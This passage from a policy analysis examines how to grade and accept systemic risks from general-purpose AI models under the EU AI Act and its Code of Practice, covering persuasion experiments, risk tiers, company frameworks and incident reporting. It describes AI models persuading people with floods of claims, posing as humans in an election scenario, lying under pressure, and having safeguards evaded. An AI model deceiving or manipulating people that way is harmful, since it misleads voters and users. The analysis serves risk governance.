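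Companies covered by both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act may want to reuse the severity grades from their platform assessments. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a provider whose model is part of a designated platform or search engine should be presumed to have met its systemic-risk duties, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. OpenAI might invoke this presumption for ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a search engine. A platform assessment may deal well with false search answers, but the risk of a biological attack does not depend on the search feature and would need its own grade. Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can work only if companies assess the risks of the model and the platform together.

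The Digital Services Act also requires the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent systemic risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first edition as largely a descriptive compilation that falls short of the law's risk-based approach. Such an overview can remind an assessor of risks to consider, but it gives little help in ranking them.

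Human rights practice has a more settled method. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company judges severity by scale (how grave the effect on a person is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (the limits on restoring victims to their earlier situation). Severity is relative here because the company compares its effects on people with each other, not with a fixed limit. If it cannot deal with all of them at once, it starts with the most severe and those that delay would make irremediable.

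The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a related method, HUDERIA, in 2024 for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider scale, scope and reversibility together with probability, and they consult people whom the system might affect. The method is voluntary. It starts from a particular system in a particular setting, such as a tool that ranks benefit claims, so a model provider has to choose some foreseeable settings before using the method.

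Gravity, the number of people affected and the possibility of repair all concern harm to individuals. The four criteria that Hacker and colleagues propose also cover collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, and the complexity that lets failures cascade. They use "scale" to mean the size of the damage, while the UN uses it to mean how badly one person suffers. An assessor who combines the two methods should define "scale" or avoid the word.

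Together these sources give five dimensions for grading a harm: how grave it is for each person, how many people it harms, how hard it is to repair, how much it harms institutions, and how far it spreads to other people and sectors. Several of the Code's contributing characteristics, such as irreversibility and cascading effects, fit these dimensions.

### Harms without a common unit

The first difficulty is comparing a death with a violation of rights. Health economists can compare death with illness by counting a year of severe illness as part of a lost year of life. That method can't measure the harm to someone whom a biased model unfairly rejects for a job, because the person is in good health. Few people would accept ranking every death above every violation of rights, since one death would then outweigh the wrongful detention of ten thousand people. Any weighting of one against the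 other is a moral judgement. An honest assessor records deaths and rights violations separately and, where they have to be ranked, explains the ranking in a sentence that others can dispute.

Adding up small harms is easier, but only for harms of the same kind. Suppose a model used in recruitment lowers the chance of an interview by one percentage point for applicants from a minority, and employers use it on two million applications from that minority. Those applicants lose about 20,000 interviews. No single applicant could notice the difference or prove it in court, so complaints would provide almost no evidence of the harm, and an assessor who judged only the typical case would call it trivial. The total is large, but it doesn't show that the whole loss falls on one group, which a reader needs to know to judge how serious it is.

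Some harm to an institution does not show up in a count of individual victims. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) distinguishes risks that arise from a system, such as a platform or a widely used model, from risks to a system that society depends on, such as public debate. Palumbo argues that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act cover both. He reasons that if "systemic" referred only to the origin of a risk, the legislators would not have needed a new category, since any ordinary risk assessment has to consider how a risk spreads. He proposes using the EU's constitutional law to identify the systems that need protection.

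Palumbo writes that there is no unified theory of how digital technology endangers such systems. An engineer can calculate when a bridge will fail, but nobody has a comparable model for public debate. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on a related "convergence problem", in which computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists may each model a systemic risk soundly and still reach incompatible results. Companies and regulators have no principled way to choose between those results.

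An assessor can narrow the problem by naming the institution and what it has to do. An election, for example, has to let voters inform themselves, count their votes correctly and produce a result that the losers accept. The assessor can then ask which of these functions a scenario would damage, for how long and in how many member states. Harm to institutions does not rise steadily with the number of people involved. Two thousand fraudulent votes can put the wrong government in office when an election is decided by a thousand votes, but they do not change the result when one side wins by a million.

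### What experiments show about AI persuasion

Harmful manipulation is one of the four specified risks, and the evidence on it is now unusually good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, supported the work.

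In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that argued for the position, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference from that group.

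The AI models moved participants by about 14 points. Ordinary people recruited online moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Coaching with the same AI that had beaten them raised their score to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

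The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

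In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by about 7 pence.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 people from the first three experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversation. By then, the AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An assessor who used only the immediate result would overstate the AI's lasting effect about sevenfold.

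The experiments measured small donations and opinions on policies, not votes. The participants were paid volunteers, whereas most voters would ignore a stranger's message. The main comparison is also between AI and people, so it does not show how much more persuasive today's models are than older ones.

### How many votes might that move?

To turn these results into votes, an assessor has to assume several things that the experiments did not test. Suppose that a campaign uses AI models posing as people to argue for one side in a national election. The number of votes it changes is N × r × (d ÷ 100) × c, where:

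- N is the number of people who vote, here 10 million;
- r is the share of them who have one full conversation with the AI, here 5 percent, or 500,000 people;
- d is the average shift in attitude, in points, that remains on polling day;
- c converts a shift in attitude into a change of vote.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured d but not c. A ten-point shift in average attitude changes one vote in a hundred if c is 0.1, and ten in a hundred if c is 1. The calculation also assumes that real voters respond like the volunteers, that every conversation pushes the same way, and that the other side doesn't do the same.

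| Assumed conversion | Conversations ten months earlier (d = 1.9) | Conversations just before the vote (d = 12.9) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1 | 950 votes | 6,450 votes |
| c = 1 | 9,500 votes | 64,500 votes |

If each of these voters switched from one leading candidate to the other, the margin would change by twice the number shown. In the first cell, that is 1,900 votes, or about 0.02 percent of the total. In the last, it is 129,000 votes, or 1.3 percent, enough to decide some national elections. The uncertainty in d is much smaller than in c. The confidence interval for the ten-month effect puts the number in the first cell between 200 and 1,650, whereas the choice of c multiplies it by ten.

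Reach matters just as much, since doubling r doubles every figure. Half a million conversations of 14 minutes each would take about 117,000 hours and cost more than £16 million at the £140 an hour that the researchers paid the canvassers. An AI model can hold the conversations for far less, so its main effect on elections may be that more campaigns can afford persuasion on this scale. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass campaigns. In practice, it is harder to estimate how many voters would talk to a machine about politics for a quarter of an hour.

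Campaigns exist to persuade voters, so a changed vote is not in itself a harm. The Code describes the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, particularly where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. In this scenario, the deception consists of false claims and machines posing as people. An assessor should therefore grade the number of people deceived and the damage to the election separately from the number of votes changed, because deceiving half a million people would be wrong even if no votes changed.

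### Three risks on the same scale

Each grade needs a written description, or anchor, so that a second assessor can check a rating such as "high". The anchors below are illustrations, because neither the Act nor the Code provides any, and another assessor could reasonably draw the lines between grades elsewhere.

| Dimension | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity for each person | Distress, loss or deception that leaves the person's life and main rights intact | Injury, illness or loss of a right that treatment or a court can largely put right | Death, permanent injury or long loss of liberty |
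| People harmed | Under 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Difficulty of repair | The earlier situation returns within months | Recovery takes years or remains partial | Nobody can restore the earlier situation |
| Harm to institutions | Institutions work about as well as before | An institution works badly for a time, or many people stop trusting it | An institution can no longer do its basic job |
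| Spread | The harm stays with the people first affected | It reaches other sectors or countries, but slowly enough to contain | It sets off further failures faster than authorities can respond |

The next table applies these anchors to one scenario for each of three risks. In the first, a small group uses a model to get past steps where it would otherwise have failed and releases a contagious pathogen that infects two million people in several member states. The second is the campaign described above, in which most conversations contain false claims and the result is close.

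The third scenario concerns a fault in a chatbot that makes it encourage despairing or delusional thoughts for four weeks, until the company corrects it. The lower of the two earlier estimates for the EU is that 139,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning. If they are different people each week, the fault affects about 556,000 of them. If we assume that it makes 1 percent of them worse, about 5,600 people come to harm. If we also assume that it raises each person's risk of suicide by one in 100,000, five or six of the 556,000 die.

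| Dimension | Biological attack | AI persuasion in an election | Harm to users' mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity for each person | High: many of those infected die | Low: voters believe false claims but can still vote | High: some users die by suicide |
| People harmed | High: 2 million | Medium: up to 500,000 deceived | Low: about 5,600 |
| Difficulty of repair | High: the deaths are final | Medium: opinions mostly drift back, but the government stays in office for years | High: the deaths are final |
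| Harm to institutions | High: hospitals cannot treat other emergencies | Medium: many voters no longer trust the result | Low: services are busier but cope |
| Spread | High: infection outpaces the response | Medium: the new government also votes on EU laws | Low: the harm stays mostly with users and their families |

These grades measure severity only. Probability needs a separate estimate, and the order may well be reversed, since widely used chatbots have already had faults of the third kind, while a biological attack on this scale would require success at each of many steps.

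The biological grades also depend on the choice of pathogen. If it did not spread from person to person, the grades for numbers and spread could fall to "low" while those for gravity and repair stayed "high". The election's "low" for gravity is disputable, because someone who regards a free and informed vote as a basic right might grade the deception "medium". The weak point in the mental health column is the assumption that the fault worsened people's mental health, which cannot be established from user counts alone.

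Gravity and numbers also need to be read together. The third column lists gravity as "high" and the number of people harmed as about 5,600, which a hurried reader could take to mean 5,600 deaths. An assessor avoids this by giving the number of people at each level of harm, here five or six deaths and thousands of people whose condition worsened.

### Why the grades cannot be averaged

Replacing the words with numbers and averaging them can make very different risks look equally severe. If "low" is 1, "medium" is 2 and "high" is 3, the biological attack averages 3 and the other two risks both average 1.8, though one of those two deceives half a million people and the other kills a few.

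The tie results from the choice of numbers. The grades are ordinal, meaning that "high" is worse than "medium" by an unknown amount, so any numbers that keep the order describe them equally well. With 1, 2 and 10, the mental health scenario scores 4.6 and the election still scores 1.8. With 1, 5 and 6, the ranking reverses, and the election scores 4.2 while the mental health scenario scores 3.

Many risk matrices multiply an ordinal severity score by an ordinal probability score, which has the same flaw. Taking the highest grade on any dimension as the overall grade avoids the arithmetic, but it treats a "high" for spread as equal to a "high" for gravity, and it would give five or six deaths the same grade as a pandemic.

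The biological attack is at least as severe as the other two scenarios on every dimension, so it ranks first whatever weight an assessor gives each dimension. The election and mental health scenarios are each more severe than the other on some dimensions, so ranking them requires someone to choose weights. An assessor who needs a ranking can state the choice in words, for example that a few deaths from a preventable fault are worse than the deception of many voters, or the reverse, and give reasons. The AI Office can dispute those reasons more easily than a score of 1.8.

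### Signs of bad grading

In a bad assessment, only the harms that someone could count tend to score high. Cyberattacks have repair costs and biological attacks have casualty estimates, but manipulation and discrimination have neither and end up as "moderate". A reviewer can check for this by asking what evidence would have given manipulation or discrimination the top grade. If no evidence could have, the scale ruled out that grade before anyone assessed the risk. This is less likely when the scale includes reference points for how hard a harm is to repair and for damage to institutions, and when assessors use evidence from the people affected.

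Assessors sometimes write the anchors after choosing the score. A provider that wants to call a risk "medium" can draw the line for "high" just above its estimate. A threshold of 10,000 people looks suspicious when the estimate is 9,800, and so does an anchor so detailed that it fits only one scenario. The Code requires signatories to log changes to their safety and security framework, with dates and reasons, so a provider that puts its anchors in the framework before testing can prove to a reviewer that they came first. A provider that keeps them in a separate spreadsheet may be unable to prove this.

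A provider can also lower a severity grade for the wrong reason. In its report to the AI Office, a signatory must compare its systemic risks when safeguards are in place with those when the model is tested at its full ability. A filter that refuses most questions about pathogens makes an attack less probable, but an attack that succeeds anyway kills just as many people. A provider that lowers the severity grade because of the filter has either counted the filter under both probability and severity or counted it under severity instead of probability. Other safeguards do reduce severity. A limit on the length and speed of replies would have cut the AI's persuasive effect in the experiments by roughly a third, and a cap on the number of conversations would reduce the number of people a campaign could deceive.

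Having two assessors grade the same scenario independently shows how much the grades depend on who assigns them. If one writes "low" and the other "high", the anchor is probably unclear or they disagree about values, and the written assessment should show which. Unanimous grades from a team that graded together are weaker evidence than they look, because the first person to speak may have set them.

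A provider can also test its scale on a past incident. On the anchors above, Grok's fake sexual images would score at least "medium" for gravity and "high" for repair. The number of people harmed is unknown because the published estimates count images, not victims. If a scale graded this incident "low" on every dimension, the provider would need to rewrite the scale before using it on an unreleased model.

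## Setting risk tiers and deciding whether a risk is acceptable

A provider with good estimates of probability and severity still has to decide whether to release the model. Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, signatories write down their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, compare the model with them, and go ahead only if it meets them.

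### The steps of Commitment 4

For each systemic risk on its list, the provider defines "systemic risk tiers". The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes each tier as corresponding to a certain level of systemic risk. Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define the tiers by what a model can do, to be able to measure whether a model has reached them, and to include at least one tier that the current model has not reached. The provider may add other metrics, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk.

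A tier for cyber offence might begin when a model can complete half of the hacking tasks that take an expert a full working day. Testers can check that threshold, unlike one that began when a model "seriously helps criminals". A tier that began at 1,000 deaths would also fail, because it describes a harm and not a capability.

Because of the unreached tier, the provider must plan for a more dangerous model before it has one. Its safety and security framework must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the provider's models will pass the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as the provider explains its assumptions.

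The final Code does not require providers to set a tier at which they would stop, so a company could define three tiers with heavier safeguards at each and never name a level it would refuse to reach. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) quotes a passage that requires at least one tier at which the risk counts as unacceptable, and that lets providers define tiers by harmful outcomes or expected harm instead of capabilities. The passage seems to come from an earlier draft. Neither rule is in the final Code, so the final text is further from a numeric harm threshold than that draft was.

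For risks outside the four specified ones, a provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For discrimination, for example, it could set a maximum gap between the scores a model gives to equally qualified applicants from different groups. For fake sexual images, it could limit the share of such requests the model fulfils. The four specified risks have no such exception, so a provider must set a measurable capability tier even for manipulation.

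The provider then applies its criteria with a safety margin. The Code does not set the margin's size, but the margin must allow for changes in the sources of risk, weaknesses in the provider's tests, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete tasks that take an expert eight hours. Outside testers have usually got the provider's models to complete tasks 50 percent longer than its own staff could, and the provider expects later improvements to double the task length. The provider should treat the tier as reached when its own tests show the model completing tasks that take an expert 2 hours and 40 minutes (8 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 2).

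The provider must also judge the overall risk. If five independent risks each carry a 2 percent yearly chance of severe harm, the chance that at least one causes such harm in a given year is nearly 10 percent. The provider could accept each of the five and still find the total too high. The risks may also not be independent. One trick for evading safeguards could get a model to help with both weapons and cyberattacks, which makes it more likely that several harms occur together.

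METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) points out that the Code prescribes no method for this judgement. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its draft includes examples from other frameworks, one of which sets a limit of 10 percent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If five providers each reached that limit, and the chances were independent, the yearly chance of at least one such attack would be 41 percent. Article 55 refers to risks "at Union level", but under Commitment 4 each provider judges only its own models.

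Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so it cannot put off the decision until launch. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, it must act before proceeding, such as by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model from the market. It must then repeat the assessment.

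Finally, the provider puts its reasons in writing. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report, the document on each model that signatories send to the AI Office, to contain:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

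The AI Office receives this report by the time the model goes on the market and does not have to approve it first. A signatory acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send its reasons for proceeding without delay. The AI Office should have the signatory's general criteria earlier, because the signatory must finalise its framework at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days.

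### Who decides how much harm is too much

Commitment 4 allows two signatories to choose limits a hundredfold apart. One could accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance that its model enables a deadly attack, while the other accepts only 1 in 10,000. Each would have to justify its choice, but neither would exceed a limit set in the Act or the Code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, which supports the Code, similarly says that companies must decide beforehand what levels of risk are acceptable.

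The Code does use figures elsewhere. Signatories have ten days to report a death, must include at least five random samples from each relevant test in the Model Report, and must protect their models against attackers comparable to ten professionals with up to €1 million. The security requirement comes closest to a safety standard because it sets a minimum that every signatory must meet. The Code sets no corresponding limit on risk to the public, such as a maximum probability of mass casualties.

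This may be because a company can hire ten professionals and see whether they break in, whereas checking a limit on deaths would require estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. A limit would also require a public authority to name a number it would tolerate. Aviation authorities do this, requiring that catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, but they have decades of records about how parts fail.

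Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that access to companies' documents is not enough, because safety also involves taking positions on what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. This would help outsiders, who under the Code receive at most summaries of the framework and the Model Report. The AI Office already gets providers' justifications, so its harder problem is deciding when one is inadequate.

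The main textual basis for such a decision is the word "appropriate", which the Code applies to both the tiers and the safety margin. The glossary defines it partly in terms of best practice, meaning what providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves. The AI Office could therefore identify an unusually lax tier by comparing it with stricter ones. If every provider were lax, that comparison would not work, and the AI Office would have to base its argument on the state of the art or the Act itself.

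Competition adds to the problem because some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go further than it otherwise would if a rival has released a potentially unsafe system. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had one. The argument is that another model adds little danger if attackers can already get help from a rival's. But Measure 4.2 concerns the risks from the provider's own model and makes no exception for what rivals do. A rival's release may lower the estimated risk that one more model adds, but every company that relies on this gives the next company the same excuse.

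The AI Office addressed these clauses on 17 July 2026 at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs to help signatories apply the Code consistently. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office emphasised that companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE's account includes no test for what counts as exceptional.

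### From a harm to a tier in METR's example

METR wrote its example framework for a hypothetical developer that wants to follow the Code, and published versions in August and November 2025. It left some sections blank for companies to fill in. In the November version, METR states that it does not consider the framework state of the art or sufficient to make risks acceptable. The example is useful because it shows each step from a harm to a test result.

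The harm from cyber offence is damage to critical infrastructure, large-scale data theft or widespread disruption. Such attacks now need teams of skilled people, and a model that did their work at the same cost or less would remove that need. METR therefore sets a tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. In November it added a higher tier at 40 hours, for campaigns that last several days.

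At the eight-hour tier, the developer checks the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. At the 40-hour tier, it admits only vetted users and limits how much they can do, so that nobody can run a sustained campaign.

The last step is the weak one, because nothing in the example shows that serious damage becomes likely at eight hours rather than at four or twenty. METR notes that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm, and its sample scenarios give the economic damage only as "$X billion". A company that copied the tier would still have to show how the hours relate to the damage.

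A model reaches the weapons tier if it significantly raises the chance that non-experts succeed with a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. But no test of a model can measure that death toll. In practice, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it scores about as well on biology benchmarks as three models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think), whose developers had adopted extra safeguards as a precaution. The threshold therefore depends more on three companies' caution than on an estimate of deaths.

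The focus on casualties also narrows the range of risks the tier covers. METR leaves out nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to obtain, a reason that concerns probability and may well be sound. It leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people. That reason is doubtful under the EU definition, since a radioactive device could close a city centre for years while killing almost nobody. A signatory that followed METR here would need some other way to cover a risk that the Code names explicitly.

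Between August and November, METR raised its tier for automated AI research from projects that take experts eight hours to projects that take them 40. The new tier may be a better estimate of where the danger begins, but a company would also make this change if its models were about to reach a tier and it wanted to avoid the consequences. Raising a tier should require new evidence about harm, and the fact that models have improved is not such evidence. A signatory has to log its reasons for such a change, so a reviewer can ask what the evidence was.

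For manipulation, METR lists safeguards but leaves the tier blank in both versions. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a provider could define one. A tier might begin when a model changes opinions more than elite debaters do in a controlled trial. The models in those experiments had already done this, so the provider would also need a higher tier, for example one based on how much of the effect remains months later. The provider could measure whether a model had reached such a tier, but would still have to judge how much a shift in opinion would damage an election.

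### What three signatories did

Signatories faced the same problem, and several had written policies before the Code existed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the policies in force that autumn with the Code's measures. These policies include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, xAI's Risk Management Framework of August and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions are better evidence of how companies set up tiers than of the limits they currently apply.

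OpenAI first defined severe harm, partly by deaths and economic damage. A model reached the "High" level if it could amplify existing pathways to such harm and the "Critical" level if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI then described the capabilities for each level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracked only risks that met several conditions, including that the harm be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

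Google DeepMind identified the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need along each, which it called "critical capability levels". Unlike OpenAI, it included a level for manipulation, which a model would reach if it could cause severe harm by substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. This definition is close to the Code's description of the risk, but "substantially" needs a figure before anyone can measure it.

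xAI set its limits for release mainly by behaviour. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted help, such as with weapons, and lie in fewer than half the cases on a benchmark that tests honesty under pressure. These limits are easy to measure, but they describe how a model responds once its safeguards are in place. Under Measure 4.1 a tier for the specified risks must concern capabilities, so a low answer rate would not be enough by itself. Someone who broke the safeguards would still have everything the model could do.

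| Framework | How it gets from harm to a tier | Manipulation | Other risks to rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's example, November 2025 | Names a harm, then a task length or benchmark result that stands for it | Tier left blank | No tier drafted, but the developer must add criteria for every identified risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Asks whether a model strengthens existing pathways to severe harm or opens new ones | Handled outside the framework | No tier |
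| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Finds the minimum capabilities needed along a path to severe harm | Has its own level | No tier |
| xAI, August 2025 | Limits how often the model answers restricted requests or lies | No separate tier | No tier |

None of the three companies had a tier for discrimination or privacy. This did not necessarily breach the Code, because a provider needs criteria for such a risk only after identifying it as systemic. A signatory may also give the AI Office a fuller framework than its public policy. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code.

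The gap still follows from the method, because a company that starts from mass deaths or enormous losses and works backwards to capabilities will not arrive at biased hiring or fake sexual images, however many people they affect. To cover them, a company would have to start from the EU's list of effects. For image abuse, xAI's kind of limit would be more useful than a capability tier, since the danger comes from how readily the model complies with requests for such images.

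### When users multiply but the tier stays the same

A capability tier depends on what a model can do, so it stays the same when the model gains users, even though the risk rises. Suppose one user in 10 million tries to make a biological weapon with the model's help, and each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success. With 10 million users there is one attempt, and the chance of an attack is 0.1 percent. With 100 million users there are ten attempts, and the chance is about 1 percent. For harm from everyday use, such as a chatbot worsening some users' distress, the same growth in users multiplies the number of victims by ten.

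The Code lets providers deal with this by adding metrics to a tier. A company could define a tier by a capability together with more than 50 million monthly users in the EU, or by an estimate of expected harm. These additions are optional, so tiers that ignore reach are still valid. For the four specified risks, reach can only supplement capabilities. For other systemic risks, a provider could use a limit on reach alone if it showed that tiers were unsuitable.

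The safety margin is a firmer basis because it is compulsory. It must take account of possible changes in the sources of systemic risk, and Appendix 1.3 of the Code includes the numbers of business users and end-users among those sources. A provider that expects its user base to grow tenfold should therefore allow for that growth in its margin, however it defines its tiers. The final decision must also take account of the estimated probability and severity, so a provider cannot rely only on its model being below a tier.

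After release, Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report and carry out a full new assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined, for example by a material change in the model's use or in the products that contain it. A tenfold increase in users should qualify, although the text gives no figure. A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the update before releasing the change, but when the number of users grows by itself, the signatory has only to finish within a reasonable time after it becomes aware of the problem. By then the new users are already exposed.

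Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances" are unchanged. It is unclear whether the number of users is an affordance, because the Code lists it under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources" without saying which it is. METR counts it as an affordance, which would mean that growth in users ends the exemption. If it is not an affordance, a provider could skip the regular update for a model whose users had multiplied, though it would still have to act on a material change in use.

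A provider can remove most of this uncertainty itself. Measure 7.2 requires it to list the conditions under which its justification would fail, so it can write that the justification holds up to, say, 50 million monthly users in the EU. Passing that number would then be another ground for an update under Measure 7.6. The provider can also schedule lighter tests at each doubling of users, since the Code mentions user access as a possible trigger for them. METR's example ties such tests to computing power, new tools and other changes, but not to the number of users. If a Model Report for a popular chatbot does not state how many users its justification covers, a reviewer should ask why growth would not affect the conclusion.

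### Is the guidance too thin?

Kyrychenko and colleagues, who reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents, conclude that the EU rules specify what companies must measure but offer no concrete method for doing it, so each company has to invent its own. Although they rely partly on wording that is not in the final Code, their criticism still applies because the final text is no more specific about method. The lack of a manipulation tier in METR's framework supports their criticism. METR specialises in testing dangerous capabilities, and if it did not propose a tier, a smaller developer can hardly be expected to find one easily.

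The drafters defend this approach in the Code's recitals, which state that finding the most effective methods for ensuring safety "remains an evolving challenge" and that the Code should encourage providers to improve them. A fixed test might soon be out of date, and companies would optimise their models for it. Anthropic also argued for flexibility when it announced that it would sign the Code, noting that it had refined its own policy several times in nearly two years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. Most companies previously had no duty to justify these decisions to regulators, even a vague one.

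Immature methods are a good reason not to prescribe a single benchmark for all providers, but a weaker reason to let a company leave its tiers unexplained. A provider that sets a threshold at eight hours of expert work can at least state which harm it expects above that threshold, roughly how likely it thinks the harm is, and how sure it is. The glossary is a basis for requiring this, since a tier that corresponds to no stated level of risk does not meet its definition.

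A statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu urged the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and the AI Office to advise continuously on how to comply. At the July meeting with signatories where it warned about marginal-risk clauses, the AI Office also explained how data on real-world use can contribute to risk assessments, which is directly relevant to reach.

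The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8, which concerns who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of each measure, compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist. Officials can use it to check whether a company has separated the people who build a model from those who monitor its risks. It does not deal with how much risk those people may accept. The same method would suit Commitment 4, where a checklist could require companies to state the harm behind each tier and the number of users assumed in each justification.

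## Deciding when harm that has occurred must be reported

A model may harm someone after its provider has judged its risks acceptable. Article 55 requires the provider to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, and Article 3(49) defines these by the harm that has occurred. This gives the Act a second test of severity, which harm to a single person can meet.

### Four kinds of harm

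Under the definition, as AGORA reproduces it, an incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these results:

- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption;
- someone breaches obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

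If one person dies after taking a dose of medicine that a chatbot recommended, the death is a serious incident, even if the chatbot never repeats the mistake. On its own, it is not a systemic risk, because Article 3(65) requires a significant impact on the Union market and a capacity to spread at scale. A provider must assess the risk of an epidemic, but it has nothing to report until harm occurs. A team that handles both assessment and reporting can mistakenly apply the systemic-risk test and decide that one death is too small to report.

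Harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment must be "serious" to require a report. The clause on fundamental rights doesn't include that word, so on a literal reading a single breach is enough. That could produce many reports. If a model with 185.6 million monthly users in the EU unlawfully disclosed private data about one person per million users each month, there would be about 186 breaches a month. The Code makes this more manageable by letting a signatory combine similar incidents that occur close together in one report, as long as it meets the deadline for the earliest.

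The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 applies to models. A chatbot, for example, is a system, and the model is one part of it. Under the Code, the test is whether the involvement of the signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. A provider may therefore have to report a death connected with another company's product if that product runs on the provider's model.

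### What the Commission's guidance covers

The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents on 26 September 2025. It covers Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft's fourth paragraph mentions the separate duty for general-purpose models but excludes it from the guidance (European Commission, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, 2025, hosted by an Italian banking law site). The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, according to the consultancy RSM, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version.

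The draft still matters because both duties rely on Article 3(49). According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft treats a breach of fundamental rights as reportable only if it is significant and on a large scale. A model provider could argue that the same words must have the same meaning in Article 55. But the draft excludes general-purpose models, so it supports that argument only weakly, and the definition in Article 3(49) does not require a breach of rights to be large in scale. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, it is safer to report clear individual breaches and group similar ones. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* advises companies that fall under both regimes to align their reporting processes where possible.

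The Commission has published a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates it to 4 November 2025 and notes that its fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code. The form helps a provider decide what to write, but not whether an incident is serious enough to report.

### The Code's deadlines

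Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets four deadlines for an initial report. They are presumably counted in calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" for some other duties but not here.
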